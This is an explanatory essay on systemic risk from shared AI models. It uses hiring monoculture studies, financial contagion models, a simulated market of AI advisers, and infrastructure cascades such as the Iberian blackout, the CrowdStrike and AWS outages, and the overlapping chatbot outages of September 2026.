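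Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In a standard model of ranking errors, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let the factor be 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm. The algorithm is then slightly better, and it puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for an evaluator. The firms can expect the following:

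| | First firm to choose | Second firm to choose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use evaluators | 1.43 | 1.05 | 1.241 |
| Both use the algorithm | 1.47 | 1.00 | 1.236 |

When both firms use the algorithm, it helps the firm that chooses first but hurts the second firm more. The second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas a separate evaluator might have spotted a good candidate whom the first firm overlooked. Both firms would do better if both used evaluators, but either could then raise its average to 1.277 by switching to the algorithm. Once both use the algorithm, neither will switch back alone, because its average would fall to 1.229.

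By the theorem, for evaluators of any accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that produces this trap if two conditions hold. One is that when two separate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the candidate ranked first in either ranking is better, on average, than the one ranked second. The other is that the firm that chooses second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

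The loss in this example is under half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%, as well as cases in which sharing a ranking makes no difference or even helps. A much more accurate algorithm benefits both firms. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos prove that self-interested choices achieve at least half of the best possible total in a broader version of the model, with any number of firms and ranking sources. Their proof assumes that each source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without that assumption the loss has no limit, so the guarantee is least useful when the evidence misleads everyone, which is also when a shared ranking is most dangerous.

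Firms that screen applicants with similar models may all reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a different model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms' choices had been unrelated, although some of those rejected may have been unsuited to the job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million real applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would produce. But *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models, though similar, rarely all rejected the same person. Applicants are in greater danger when firms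 all use one vendor's software than when they use different but similar models.

Developers who have only one dataset may still be able to make it less likely that several models trained on it all fail on the same person. If k models each had an independent dataset and failed on that person with probability q, they would all fail with probability q^k, which falls quickly as k grows. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves that repeated training on a single dataset can achieve a similar decline if the errors come from random choices made during training and the method meets a certain stability condition. Another run with fresh random choices may well then get the person right.

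Repeated training cannot help if the data lack the necessary evidence. For example, if one loan applicant in a thousand has an unusual but sound kind of income, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no such applicant. Every model trained on that sample may then reject all applicants with that kind of income. A sample of 5,000 cuts the chance to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, only more data can solve the problem. But companies that already train language models on most of the public internet can't easily draw a fresh sample of it.

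### Shared flaws or hard questions

All these measurements compare how often models agree with how often independent judges would, and that baseline is open to dispute. Suppose two models have nothing in common, and each is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. If half the questions are hard, each model is right 70% of the time overall. A simple baseline, based only on that overall accuracy, predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of questions. They actually match on 66%, because both do well on the easy questions and worse on the hard ones. Their errors have a correlation of 0.19, which would limit any number of such models to about five effective judges, even though the models share no flaw.

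In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much this matters on the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. After they accounted for both, most of the correlation between models disappeared, and some pairs that had seemed strongly correlated turned out to have a slightly negative correlation. Their objection carries extra weight because Garg helped write the study of 350 models and Raghavan helped prove the hiring theorem.

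Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found much the same with a similar method. Across 27,842 questions, the median agreement between models fell from 0.498 to −0.018 after he adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Only about 4% of the possible pairs among his 395 models had enough questions in common to compare. When he tested ten models on the same 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained. The models that failed together showed almost no tendency to come from the same company.

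Both results have a weakness that Jo and colleagues themselves demonstrate. The method infers a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same falsehood about a building sealant, the method would classify the question as hard and detect no monoculture. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, and the similarity appeared only after they added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. For one leaderboard, they concluded that the data were insufficient to show whether there was a monoculture. For the other, which included many open models, they found groups of similar models that matched common origins better than any specialisation by subject. They took this as evidence of some monoculture.

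Kohli got a different answer when he used an independent measure of difficulty, which was how much the 100 people had disagreed about each question. Dividing the questions into three levels of difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main collection. With ten levels, at least two-thirds of the shortfall remained unexplained on all three collections. He also estimated that ten people answering the same questions would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine models. He drew each person's answer separately from the recorded ones, so only the difficulty of the questions could make their errors coincide.

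These findings are compatible. How hard questions are for models seems to explain most of the models' joint failure, while how hard they are for people seems to explain much less. Most models therefore fail some questions that most people answer correctly. Calling these questions hard, or calling the models' failure on them a shared flaw, is largely a choice of wording.

The effective number depends on how often errors coincide, not on why. If a clinic relies on nine models and all nine fail, it is just as wrong when the case was hard as when the models had the same defect. Adjusting for difficulty also doesn't account for mistakes in a shared input. In a separate stress test, Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, and joint failures became 4.3 times as common.

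The remedy for a shared error depends on its cause. If one company's models share a defect, its customers can switch to another company. If a question is hard for every model, then switching companies, adding a tenth model to the panel, or breaking up the largest provider changes little. When people still find such a question easy, the network needs people who examine it themselves, like the physicians who listed correct diagnoses that the language models had missed. When nobody knows the answer, it needs new evidence, such as the results of burning the sealant in a laboratory.

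## Contagion and the lessons of financial crises

Contagion requires a link between the parties, unlike cases where AI models independently make the same mistake. Economists have studied contagion most closely in banking, and their models describe two channels. In the first, a borrower fails to repay its debts, and the losses can make its lenders fail too. In the second, losses spread between firms that owe each other nothing, because they all own the same asset and have to sell it at the same time.

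### How default spreads through debts

In *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001), Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe worked out what each bank pays when some banks can't pay in full. What a bank can pay depends on what its own debtors pay, so all the payments have to satisfy one rule together:

payment = the smaller of (what the bank owes) and (its outside assets + what it receives from other banks)

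Outside assets, such as mortgages, are all of a bank's assets except its claims on other banks. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. One can find it by first assuming that every bank pays in full, then reducing the payments of those that can't, and repeating the reduction until no more banks default.

Suppose bank A owes bank B 20, B owes bank C 20, and C owes its depositors 20. A has outside assets of only 12, while B and C have 5 each. A pays B 12, so B has 17 and pays all of it to C. C then has 22 and pays its depositors in full. The shortfall shrinks from 8 to 3 to nothing because B and C each began with 5 of capital, the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts. Capital absorbs a bank's losses before they reach its creditors.

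Losses in this model can only shrink as they pass from one institution to another. In *How likely is contagion in financial networks?* (2015), Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young therefore stressed mechanisms that magnify losses, such as bankruptcy costs and a loss of confidence. Both magnified losses in 2008. When Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Reserve Primary Fund, an American money market fund, had a little over 1% of its assets in Lehman's debt. The fund had promised to keep its shares at one dollar and had no capital to absorb the loss, so the shares fell to 97 cents. Investors then withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from similar funds, many of which had lent Lehman nothing.

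Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia made a harsher assumption in *Contagion in financial networks* (2010), which is that a lender recovers nothing from a borrower that defaults. This is realistic for the first days of a crisis, since bankruptcy courts take years. In their main example, each bank has lent 20% of its assets to other banks, in equal amounts to j borrowers, and has capital worth 4% of its assets. One default costs it 20%/j of its assets, and it fails if this exceeds its capital:

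20% / j > 4%, which means j < 5

When one borrower defaults, a bank with four borrowers loses 5% of its assets and fails, while a bank with ten loses 2% and survives. A bank fails if more than a fifth of its borrowers default at the same time, so a bank with twenty borrowers fails if five default at once.

### Dense networks and large shocks

Spreading loans across more banks can make a collapse less likely without making it any smaller. In Gai and Kapadia's simulations of 1,000 randomly linked banks, contagion starts among the banks that happen to have few borrowers. A denser network has fewer of these banks, so outbreaks are rarer. But once an outbreak takes hold in a dense network, the surviving banks have lent to several failed banks at once, and nearly every bank fails.

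In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved that the most densely linked network is the most stable when shocks are small but among the least stable when they are large. Suppose ten banks each have capital of 1, and one fails with losses that its lenders share equally. Its lenders are all nine other banks if the network is fully linked, or four banks if the network is split into two separate groups of five. A loss of 6 would wipe out the four lenders in the split network, but nine lenders could absorb it. A loss of 18 would wipe out all nine lenders in the fully linked network, while in the split network the other group of five would survive.

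| Loss to share | All ten banks linked | Two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Each lender loses 0.67; none fail | Each lender loses 1.5; four fail |
| 12 | Each lender loses 1.33; all nine fail | Each lender loses 3; four fail |

The links that spread a small loss thinly enough for everyone to survive also carry a large loss to everyone.

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May also pointed out in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011) that a bank lowers its own risk by holding many kinds of assets, but if every bank does so, they all end up with much the same assets. They may then all fail together, even if none has lent to another.

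### Forced sales and the Flash Crash

Identical holdings are dangerous because one owner's forced sale can force others to sell. Suppose a fund owns shares worth $100 million, bought with $90 million of borrowed money and $10 million of its own, and its lender allows it to hold shares worth at most ten times its capital. If the shares fall by 2%, its capital drops to $8 million and its limit to $80 million. It still holds $98 million of shares, so the $2 million loss forces it to sell $18 million of them. The sale pushes the price down further, and every other fund that owns the shares takes a loss and may have to sell too.

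If each 1% fall triggers sales that cause a further fall of κ%, the total fall is the first fall divided by (1 − κ). The total is twice the first fall when κ is 0.5 and five times the first fall when κ is 0.8. If κ is 1 or more, the decline in this model never stops.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 showed how fast this can happen when computers do the selling. According to the two US market regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 that afternoon to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together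 bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

The contracts lost more than 5% in under five minutes, until the exchange's computers imposed a five-second pause and buyers returned. By then the trouble had reached individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop trading after extreme price moves, so some shares had almost no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. Most prices had recovered by about three o'clock, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

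The program had the same effect as a forced sale, even though no lender had demanded the money, because nobody reconsidered the sale as the price fell. The regulators' account has critics, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he intended to cancel. But the high-speed firms' usual way of trading, which was harmless on an ordinary afternoon, made the effects of a large sale worse. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that these firms traded in much the same way during the fall as they had on the three previous days.

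The market stopped functioning for less than half an hour and recovered without a rescue, so the flash crash wasn't a systemic failure. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, observe that flash crashes have so far affected few institutions and that prices have quickly returned to their earlier levels. They worry that AI could speed up reactions throughout the financial system, not just among high-speed traders.

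### A simulated market of AI advisers

Formulas for selling have caused longer market falls. Before the crash of October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion under "portfolio insurance", a set of rules for selling shares as prices dropped. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a market to test whether AI agents that manage people's savings could recreate this danger.

The market has 20 large American shares, whose underlying returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022. Each client has an agent that runs on one provider's model and judges which shares will do well. The agent revises the portfolio when the client consults it, which happens more often after big market moves. Automatic risk rules run every day, even without a consultation. Half the agents cut their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve them when their client's portfolio has fallen by more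 than 15%. Sales push prices down, which can trigger more sales.

Kohli first calculated the effective number of independent decision-makers. He took 40% of the variation in agents' views to be personal to the client. Of the rest, he assumed that 48% was common to all models and 52% was specific to each provider. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, so two random clients would share a provider about 66% of the time. The correlation between their agents' views is then

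0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

and the effective number is 1/0.49, or about 2.0, however many clients the agents serve. Even if every client had a different provider, it would rise only to 3.5.

He then measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down over five days, using the fall that was exceeded in only 1% of periods. This fall was 1.41% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These falls were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those under a traditional robo-adviser, an automated service that held the same views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. Each ratio comes from only three runs, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. At 5% of the market, the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79. Volatility on ordinary days hardly changed, so a supervisor who watched only that would have missed the danger.

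Kohli tested several remedies with agents at 5% of the market:

| Remedy | Change in worst-case forced selling |
|---|---|
| Ten providers of equal size | No measurable effect |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Capping the agents' trading on days of heavy selling or buying | −35% |
| Giving agents different settings for their risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

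The three measures combined had no measurable cost to clients, and they cut forced selling by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. Adding providers failed because the agents' opinions mostly moved money between shares. The whole market falls when everyone sells most things at once, and in this model the risk rules cause that.

This finding follows partly from the simulation's design. The risk rules don't depend on which provider's model an agent uses, so changing providers couldn't make the rules more varied. How cautious or prone to panic real agents are may depend on their models, in which case the choice of providers could matter more.

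When only one provider went wrong, the effect on the market depended on how many agents it served. Kohli gave one provider's agents a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, but by 0.19% when it served 10%. When every provider received the same false signal, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of the number of providers.

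He also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. But in the 2008 crisis, they sold early and began buying back before the bottom, which made the crash slightly less deep. They seem most dangerous when markets fall quickly.

These results come from a simulation whose agents follow fixed rules and aren't language models. Nobody yet has large-scale data on how real language-model agents trade. The share of the market that the simulated agents manage is an assumption. The simulation also leaves out bonds and currencies, as well as investors who might soften the fall by buying cheaply from the agents or worsen it by selling ahead of them. It is good evidence that synchronised rules can be more dangerous than similar opinions, but weak evidence about the size of any future crash.

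### What officials expect

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their study for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system. They match eleven features of AI with five familiar sources of systemic risk:

- Liquidity mismatch: institutions owe money at short notice but hold assets they can't sell quickly. Trouble starts when people suddenly doubt a claim they had thought safe.
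- Common exposure: many institutions face the same risk.
- Interconnectedness: losses pass along chains of institutions or outwards from a central one.
- Lack of substitutes: few suppliers provide an essential service.
- Leverage: borrowing magnifies both booms and busts.

Cecchetti and colleagues judge that the difficulty of monitoring AI systems can worsen all five sources of systemic risk they consider. Concentration among a few providers and the use of similar models can each worsen four. They warn that these counts don't measure severity, and that the links between AI's features and these risks rest more on reasoning than on data.

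Financial herding is older than AI. Risk managers learn the same theories from the same textbooks, and four companies supply over half the market for risk-management software. The way people trust AI may add a more distinctive risk. Research has found that people were slow to trust algorithms, then trusted them blindly, and after an error abandoned them faster than they would a human adviser. Investors who had followed the same model might therefore all drop its advice at once when someone found a flaw.

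The Bank of England takes herding seriously but doesn't think dangerous uses of AI have spread far. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions about lending, insurance or trading, partly because they found the systems too unpredictable to be worth the risk. The committee expected the danger to grow, perhaps quickly, and noted that a firm has little reason to take into account the harm its agents might do to everyone else. In July the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that trading firms used the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk work.

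Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in June that agents trained in similar ways on similar data could react to a shock in the same way and amplify it (The Next Web, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). She also signalled that the Bank might need new rules. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said (Seers, Reuters, 2026). The Bank is now testing for herding in simulated markets.

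A survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives a rough measure of how much autonomy firms allow AI agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people made, 46% let agents act within set limits, and 22% gave them conditional autonomy. Only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. In late November the committee still considered agents to have limited use in systemically important functions. But the Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents showed how hard it is to control groups of agents, and that shared technologies and providers were tying the financial system more closely together.

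Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that AI agents could move deposits out of a bank faster than it can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). European Central Bank research found that institutions using the same AI technology can face shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

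The Bank's reassurance is reasonable for banks and trading firms, but it covers only part of the danger Kohli describes. His agents belong to ordinary savers, and a survey of firms would largely miss how savers use chatbots. The rules that caused the damage in his simulation are also simpler and older than advanced AI. By one estimate he cites, investors already have up to $2 trillion in strategies that manage volatility.

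### Capital, default and price in a network of beliefs

Lessons from financial crises apply to networks of people and AI only where something in the network works like default, capital or price, because most of what people and AI systems exchange is not money.

Financial default is a poor analogy for an agent's error, because a lender knows when a borrower has missed a payment, while a wrong answer from an agent can look exactly like a right one. If an agent enters the wrong bank account for a supplier, the agents that copy the entry get no comparable warning. An outage is more like a default, because everyone who depends on the service can see that it has stopped.

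Errors also spread differently from losses. If a bank defaults on equal debts to ten lenders, each bears a tenth of the loss. An agent that sends a wrong account number to ten other agents, however, passes the whole error to each of them. Dense banking networks can absorb small shocks by dividing the losses among many banks, but networks that pass on information can't dilute errors this way.

For an agent receiving a message, the closest equivalent to a bank's capital is independent evidence to check the message against. If an agent accepts a claim once more than a fifth of its sources support it, a single false source can mislead it when it has fewer than five, just as a single default can make a bank fail in Gai and Kapadia's model. A stricter rule, such as requiring a majority, gives more protection. But ten sources that all rely on the same model give much less protection than ten independent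 ones, as if a bank had counted the same reserves ten times. Catching an error doesn't use up evidence the way absorbing a loss uses up capital, although the people who do the checking have limited time.

If ten agents work in sequence, each gets its step right 98% of the time, and nobody corrects mistakes, the final result is right about 82% of the time. A check after each step that catches and corrects four-fifths of the mistakes raises that to about 96%. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that agents do best in fields such as software, where errors show up quickly. In long-range planning, there is often nothing to check a plan against, and early errors compound at every later step.

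Experiments suggest that the arrangement of the agents matters too. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), Jen-tse Huang and colleagues put mistakes into the work of one agent in small teams that wrote code, solved mathematics problems, translated and judged texts. Performance fell by 5.5% in teams where one agent directed others that also talked to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other arrangements, a one-way chain and a group of equals. Adding an agent to review messages corrected up to 96% of the errors. This is encouraging, but the teams were small and the mistakes were planted. A reviewer may be worse at catching an error that its own model also tends to make.

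Networks of people and AI have almost no counterpart to market prices. The Flash Crash ended quickly partly because anyone could see that a large company was worth more than a penny a share, and could make money by buying. A false claim about a building sealant has no public price that falls when people doubt it, and whoever disproves it may earn nothing. Prediction markets put a price on claims, but only on the few that people bet on.

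The lack of a price for beliefs also removes a danger, since nobody is forced to give up a belief because others have. But a run on trust is still possible. If a serious flaw were found in a widely used model, millions of users might turn to human experts in the same week. Each would be acting sensibly, but there would not be enough experts, just as a bank doesn't keep enough cash to repay all its depositors at once.

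Banks also know whom they have lent to, and supervisors can demand the list. Agents from different organisations increasingly deal with one another, and Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between them that no single organisation's controls can reach. A correction could travel along the same links as the error and be just as easy to copy. But someone has to know who received the error to send the correction, and agents that pass on facts often have no reason to keep a record of who received them.

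## Cascades in power grids, cloud services and AI infrastructure

A failed bank passes losses to its lenders, but a failed power line or AI service can start a cascade by shifting its work to others or by taking away something they need to run. Power engineers have studied both kinds of cascade for decades, and cloud companies now publish detailed accounts of the cascades in their own systems.

### Load shifting

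Suppose three AI providers of equal size each run at 70% of capacity. If one fails and its users divide evenly between the other two, each takes on another 35%, which raises its load to 105% of capacity. If one of those two then fails from the overload, the load on the last provider rises to 210% of its capacity.

With n equal providers that each use a share u of their capacity, one failure raises the load on each survivor to

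load = u × n / (n − 1)

The remaining providers can carry the load if u is no more than (n − 1)/n, which is 67% for three providers and 90% for ten. This assumes that all of the failed provider's users switch. In the example, the two remaining providers stay within capacity if at least one in seven of those users waits instead.

Providers differ greatly in size, so the effect of a failure depends on which one fails. Kohli's market simulation used an estimate that one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. If the users of every other service moved to that provider, its load would rise by 24%. If a quarter of its users moved to the smaller services, their combined load would double.

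An overloaded power line heats up until protective equipment disconnects it, and its whole load then shifts to other lines at once. An AI provider facing demand at 105% of capacity can instead refuse one request in 21 and serve the rest. But software often resends refused requests. If every refused request comes back a minute later, demand grows from 105% to 110%, then 115%, and reaches 150% in the tenth minute, even though the number of users hasn't grown.

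### Networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, analyzed how this kind of mutual dependence affects two networks whose nodes are linked at random. Each node has a partner in the other network and stops working if its partner stops. It also stops if it loses its connection to the main cluster of its own network, as a power station might if cut off from the grid.

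Let p be the share of nodes that survive an initial shock, k the average number of links per node, and P the share still working at the end. In a single network, a node works if it survived the shock and has at least one link to the working cluster:

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))

In the coupled networks, the node and its partner each need such a link, so the second factor is squared:

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

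With four links per node, these equations give the following results:

| Nodes that survive the shock | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 24% | 0% | 0% |

The single network collapses when fewer than 1/k (25%) of its nodes survive, and the coupled networks collapse when fewer than 2.4554/k (about 61%) survive. The single network shrinks gradually to nothing, whereas the coupled networks drop from 31% of their nodes working at the threshold to none just below it.

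The collapse is abrupt because a small working cluster can't last in both networks. Suppose 61% of nodes survived the shock and the working cluster covers only 5% of all nodes. In a single network, a surviving node has an 18% chance of a link to that cluster, so the cluster grows. In the coupled networks, a node and its partner must both have such a link. The chance of that is 18% of 18%, or about 3%, so the cluster shrinks until it is gone.

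The losses come in rounds. If the shock leaves 60% of nodes, some of those are cut off from the main cluster of the first network, which leaves 53%. Their partners in the second network fail, which breaks up that network and leaves 43%. The next rounds leave 39% and 36%, and the decline does not stop. Because the losses are smaller in the fourth and fifth rounds, someone who watched only those might think the worst was over.

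Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, meaning nodes with very many links, stop being an advantage when two networks depend on each other. Hubs make a single network more resistant to random failures, but in coupled networks a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network. For a given average number of links, coupled networks collapse after fewer failures when their links are spread more unequally among nodes.

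The model is more fragile than most real infrastructure, because each node depends entirely on one partner and has no batteries, spare suppliers or repair crews. It also assumes that the two networks depend on each other, whereas data centres need the power grid but the grid can run without chatbots. Mutual dependence is more plausible inside a computing company, where the tools that engineers use for repairs may run on the service that has broken down. That dependence would be stronger if an AI provider's engineers needed the company's own AI models to diagnose an outage.

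### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 experts investigated, and the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe for over 20 years. It was also Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

The voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and lightly loaded lines raise it. That morning, grid operators in Spain and France calmed some oscillations with measures that also reduced the load on the lines. The voltage rose but stayed within Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts. That limit was higher than Portugal's 420 and left little margin before generators would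 disconnect to protect themselves.

Several safeguards were weak at the same time. Many wind and solar plants couldn't adjust to the voltage, and some conventional plants didn't absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. Operators had to manually connect shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest.

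At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation near Granada. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across five provinces one second after that. Each loss removed voltage support and raised the voltage further for the remaining generators. By 12:33:21 all of Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

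These three losses came to about 2,000 megawatts, less than 8% of the demand that Spain lost, which the trade publication Digital Substation puts at 25,638 megawatts. Automatic systems cut off some customers, which helps when there is too little power but couldn't stop the voltage from rising. Outside Spain and Portugal, the only noticeable effect in Europe was a brief disruption in a small area of southern France. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

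### A faulty update and an empty address

The security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world on 19 July 2024 with a single file. CrowdStrike's software runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where one error can stop the whole machine. The company regularly sends out small files that describe new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a type of rule introduced that February had 21 fields, but the program that read the rules received only 20 values.

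For months this made no difference, because every rule accepted anything in the 21st field. The July file contained the first rule that looked for something specific there. The program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tests had used rules that accepted anything in that field, and the company had built its automatic checker on the assumption that there would be 21 values. Releasing the file in stages would have exposed the fault on a few machines first, but the company didn't do that.

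The CrowdStrike update crashed over 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Many were working again within hours, and about 99% were back by 29 July, ten days later. Others took longer to repair because a computer that crashes every time it starts may be unable to download the fix. This was a common-cause failure, since the same update crashed each machine and no crashed computer passed the fault to another.

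The outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in October 2025 was a true cascade. It began in Northern Virginia at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that programs find the database through DNS, the internet's address book, and that several copies of an automatic program keep the database's entry up to date. One copy was running unusually late and replaced the current entry with an old one. Another copy, which was deleting old entries, then removed it. This left the database with no address, and the automation couldn't restore it.

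Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but other services had fallen behind by then. The system that manages AWS's rental servers has to renew a "lease" on each physical machine every few minutes, and it needs the database for this. When the database came back, so many leases had expired that attempts to renew them timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". It had no established procedure for ending it, so engineers limited incoming work and restarted machines until the queue cleared at 5:28 a.m.

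New servers could then start, but a backlog delayed their network connections. Servers that weren't yet connected alternately failed and passed automatic health checks, which caused working capacity to be taken out of service. Engineers switched off this automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. The main disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after it began, although the original fault had lasted less than three hours.

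The fault was in one region, and servers that were already running stayed healthy. The effects spread far beyond that region because services elsewhere relied on it. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within an hour and a half on 3 September 2026. Outages at each of them are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once, as Walker (2026) noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway*. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the starting times for Claude and Grok from the companies' status pages, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the times of OpenAI's fault and the end of Claude's. The times below are in UTC.

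| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | Shortly after 17:00 | Outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Fix at 15:17, all clear at 16:55 | Routing error |

OpenAI's status page recorded another period of errors after the routing fix. Users complained about Google's Gemini between about 14:45 and 15:15, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap*, but Google's public service history lists no incident that day.

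Claude and Grok began to fail seven minutes apart, and shared infrastructure is the best explanation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had agreed in May to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage.

The link is still unproven. SpaceXAI didn't name the partners, and Anthropic didn't name the supplier of the infrastructure that failed. Anthropic also relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records that Claude's users received "overloaded" errors. A sudden loss of servers would produce such errors, but IsDown recorded the same ones during an outage on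 24 August, so they don't show that the failure was in Memphis.

ChatGPT's failure is harder to connect to Memphis. OpenAI blamed its own routing error, and CircleID reported no major incident at Microsoft's cloud, AWS or the network company Cloudflare that could have affected everyone.

Some users suggested that people switching from Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude. But if one provider gets 80.5% of chatbot use, and that provider is OpenAI, its load would have risen by only 24% even if every rival's users had switched to it. That figure may be too low, because coding agents use far more computing power than chats do. A surge could in principle have set off the routing error, but OpenAI hasn't reported a surge.

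Gemini is a slightly better candidate for load shifting. Its users complained during almost exactly the same half-hour as ChatGPT's routing error, when people were leaving a very large service for much smaller ones. No fault at Google has been confirmed, so this is only a guess.

Coincidence is more plausible than it sounds, because most of OpenAI's incidents are small and frequent. IsDown's *AI systems status report February 2026* (2026) lists 23 in that month, or one every 29 hours. At that rate, an unrelated incident had about a 9% chance of starting in the 2 hours and 46 minutes when Claude and Grok were both failing. The chance is lower if only larger outages are counted. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time over 90 days, which leaves about eight hours of downtime. If those hours came as four two-hour outages, the chance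 was only about 0.5%. The higher figure is probably the better guide, because Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status record, lists the September incident as "minor".

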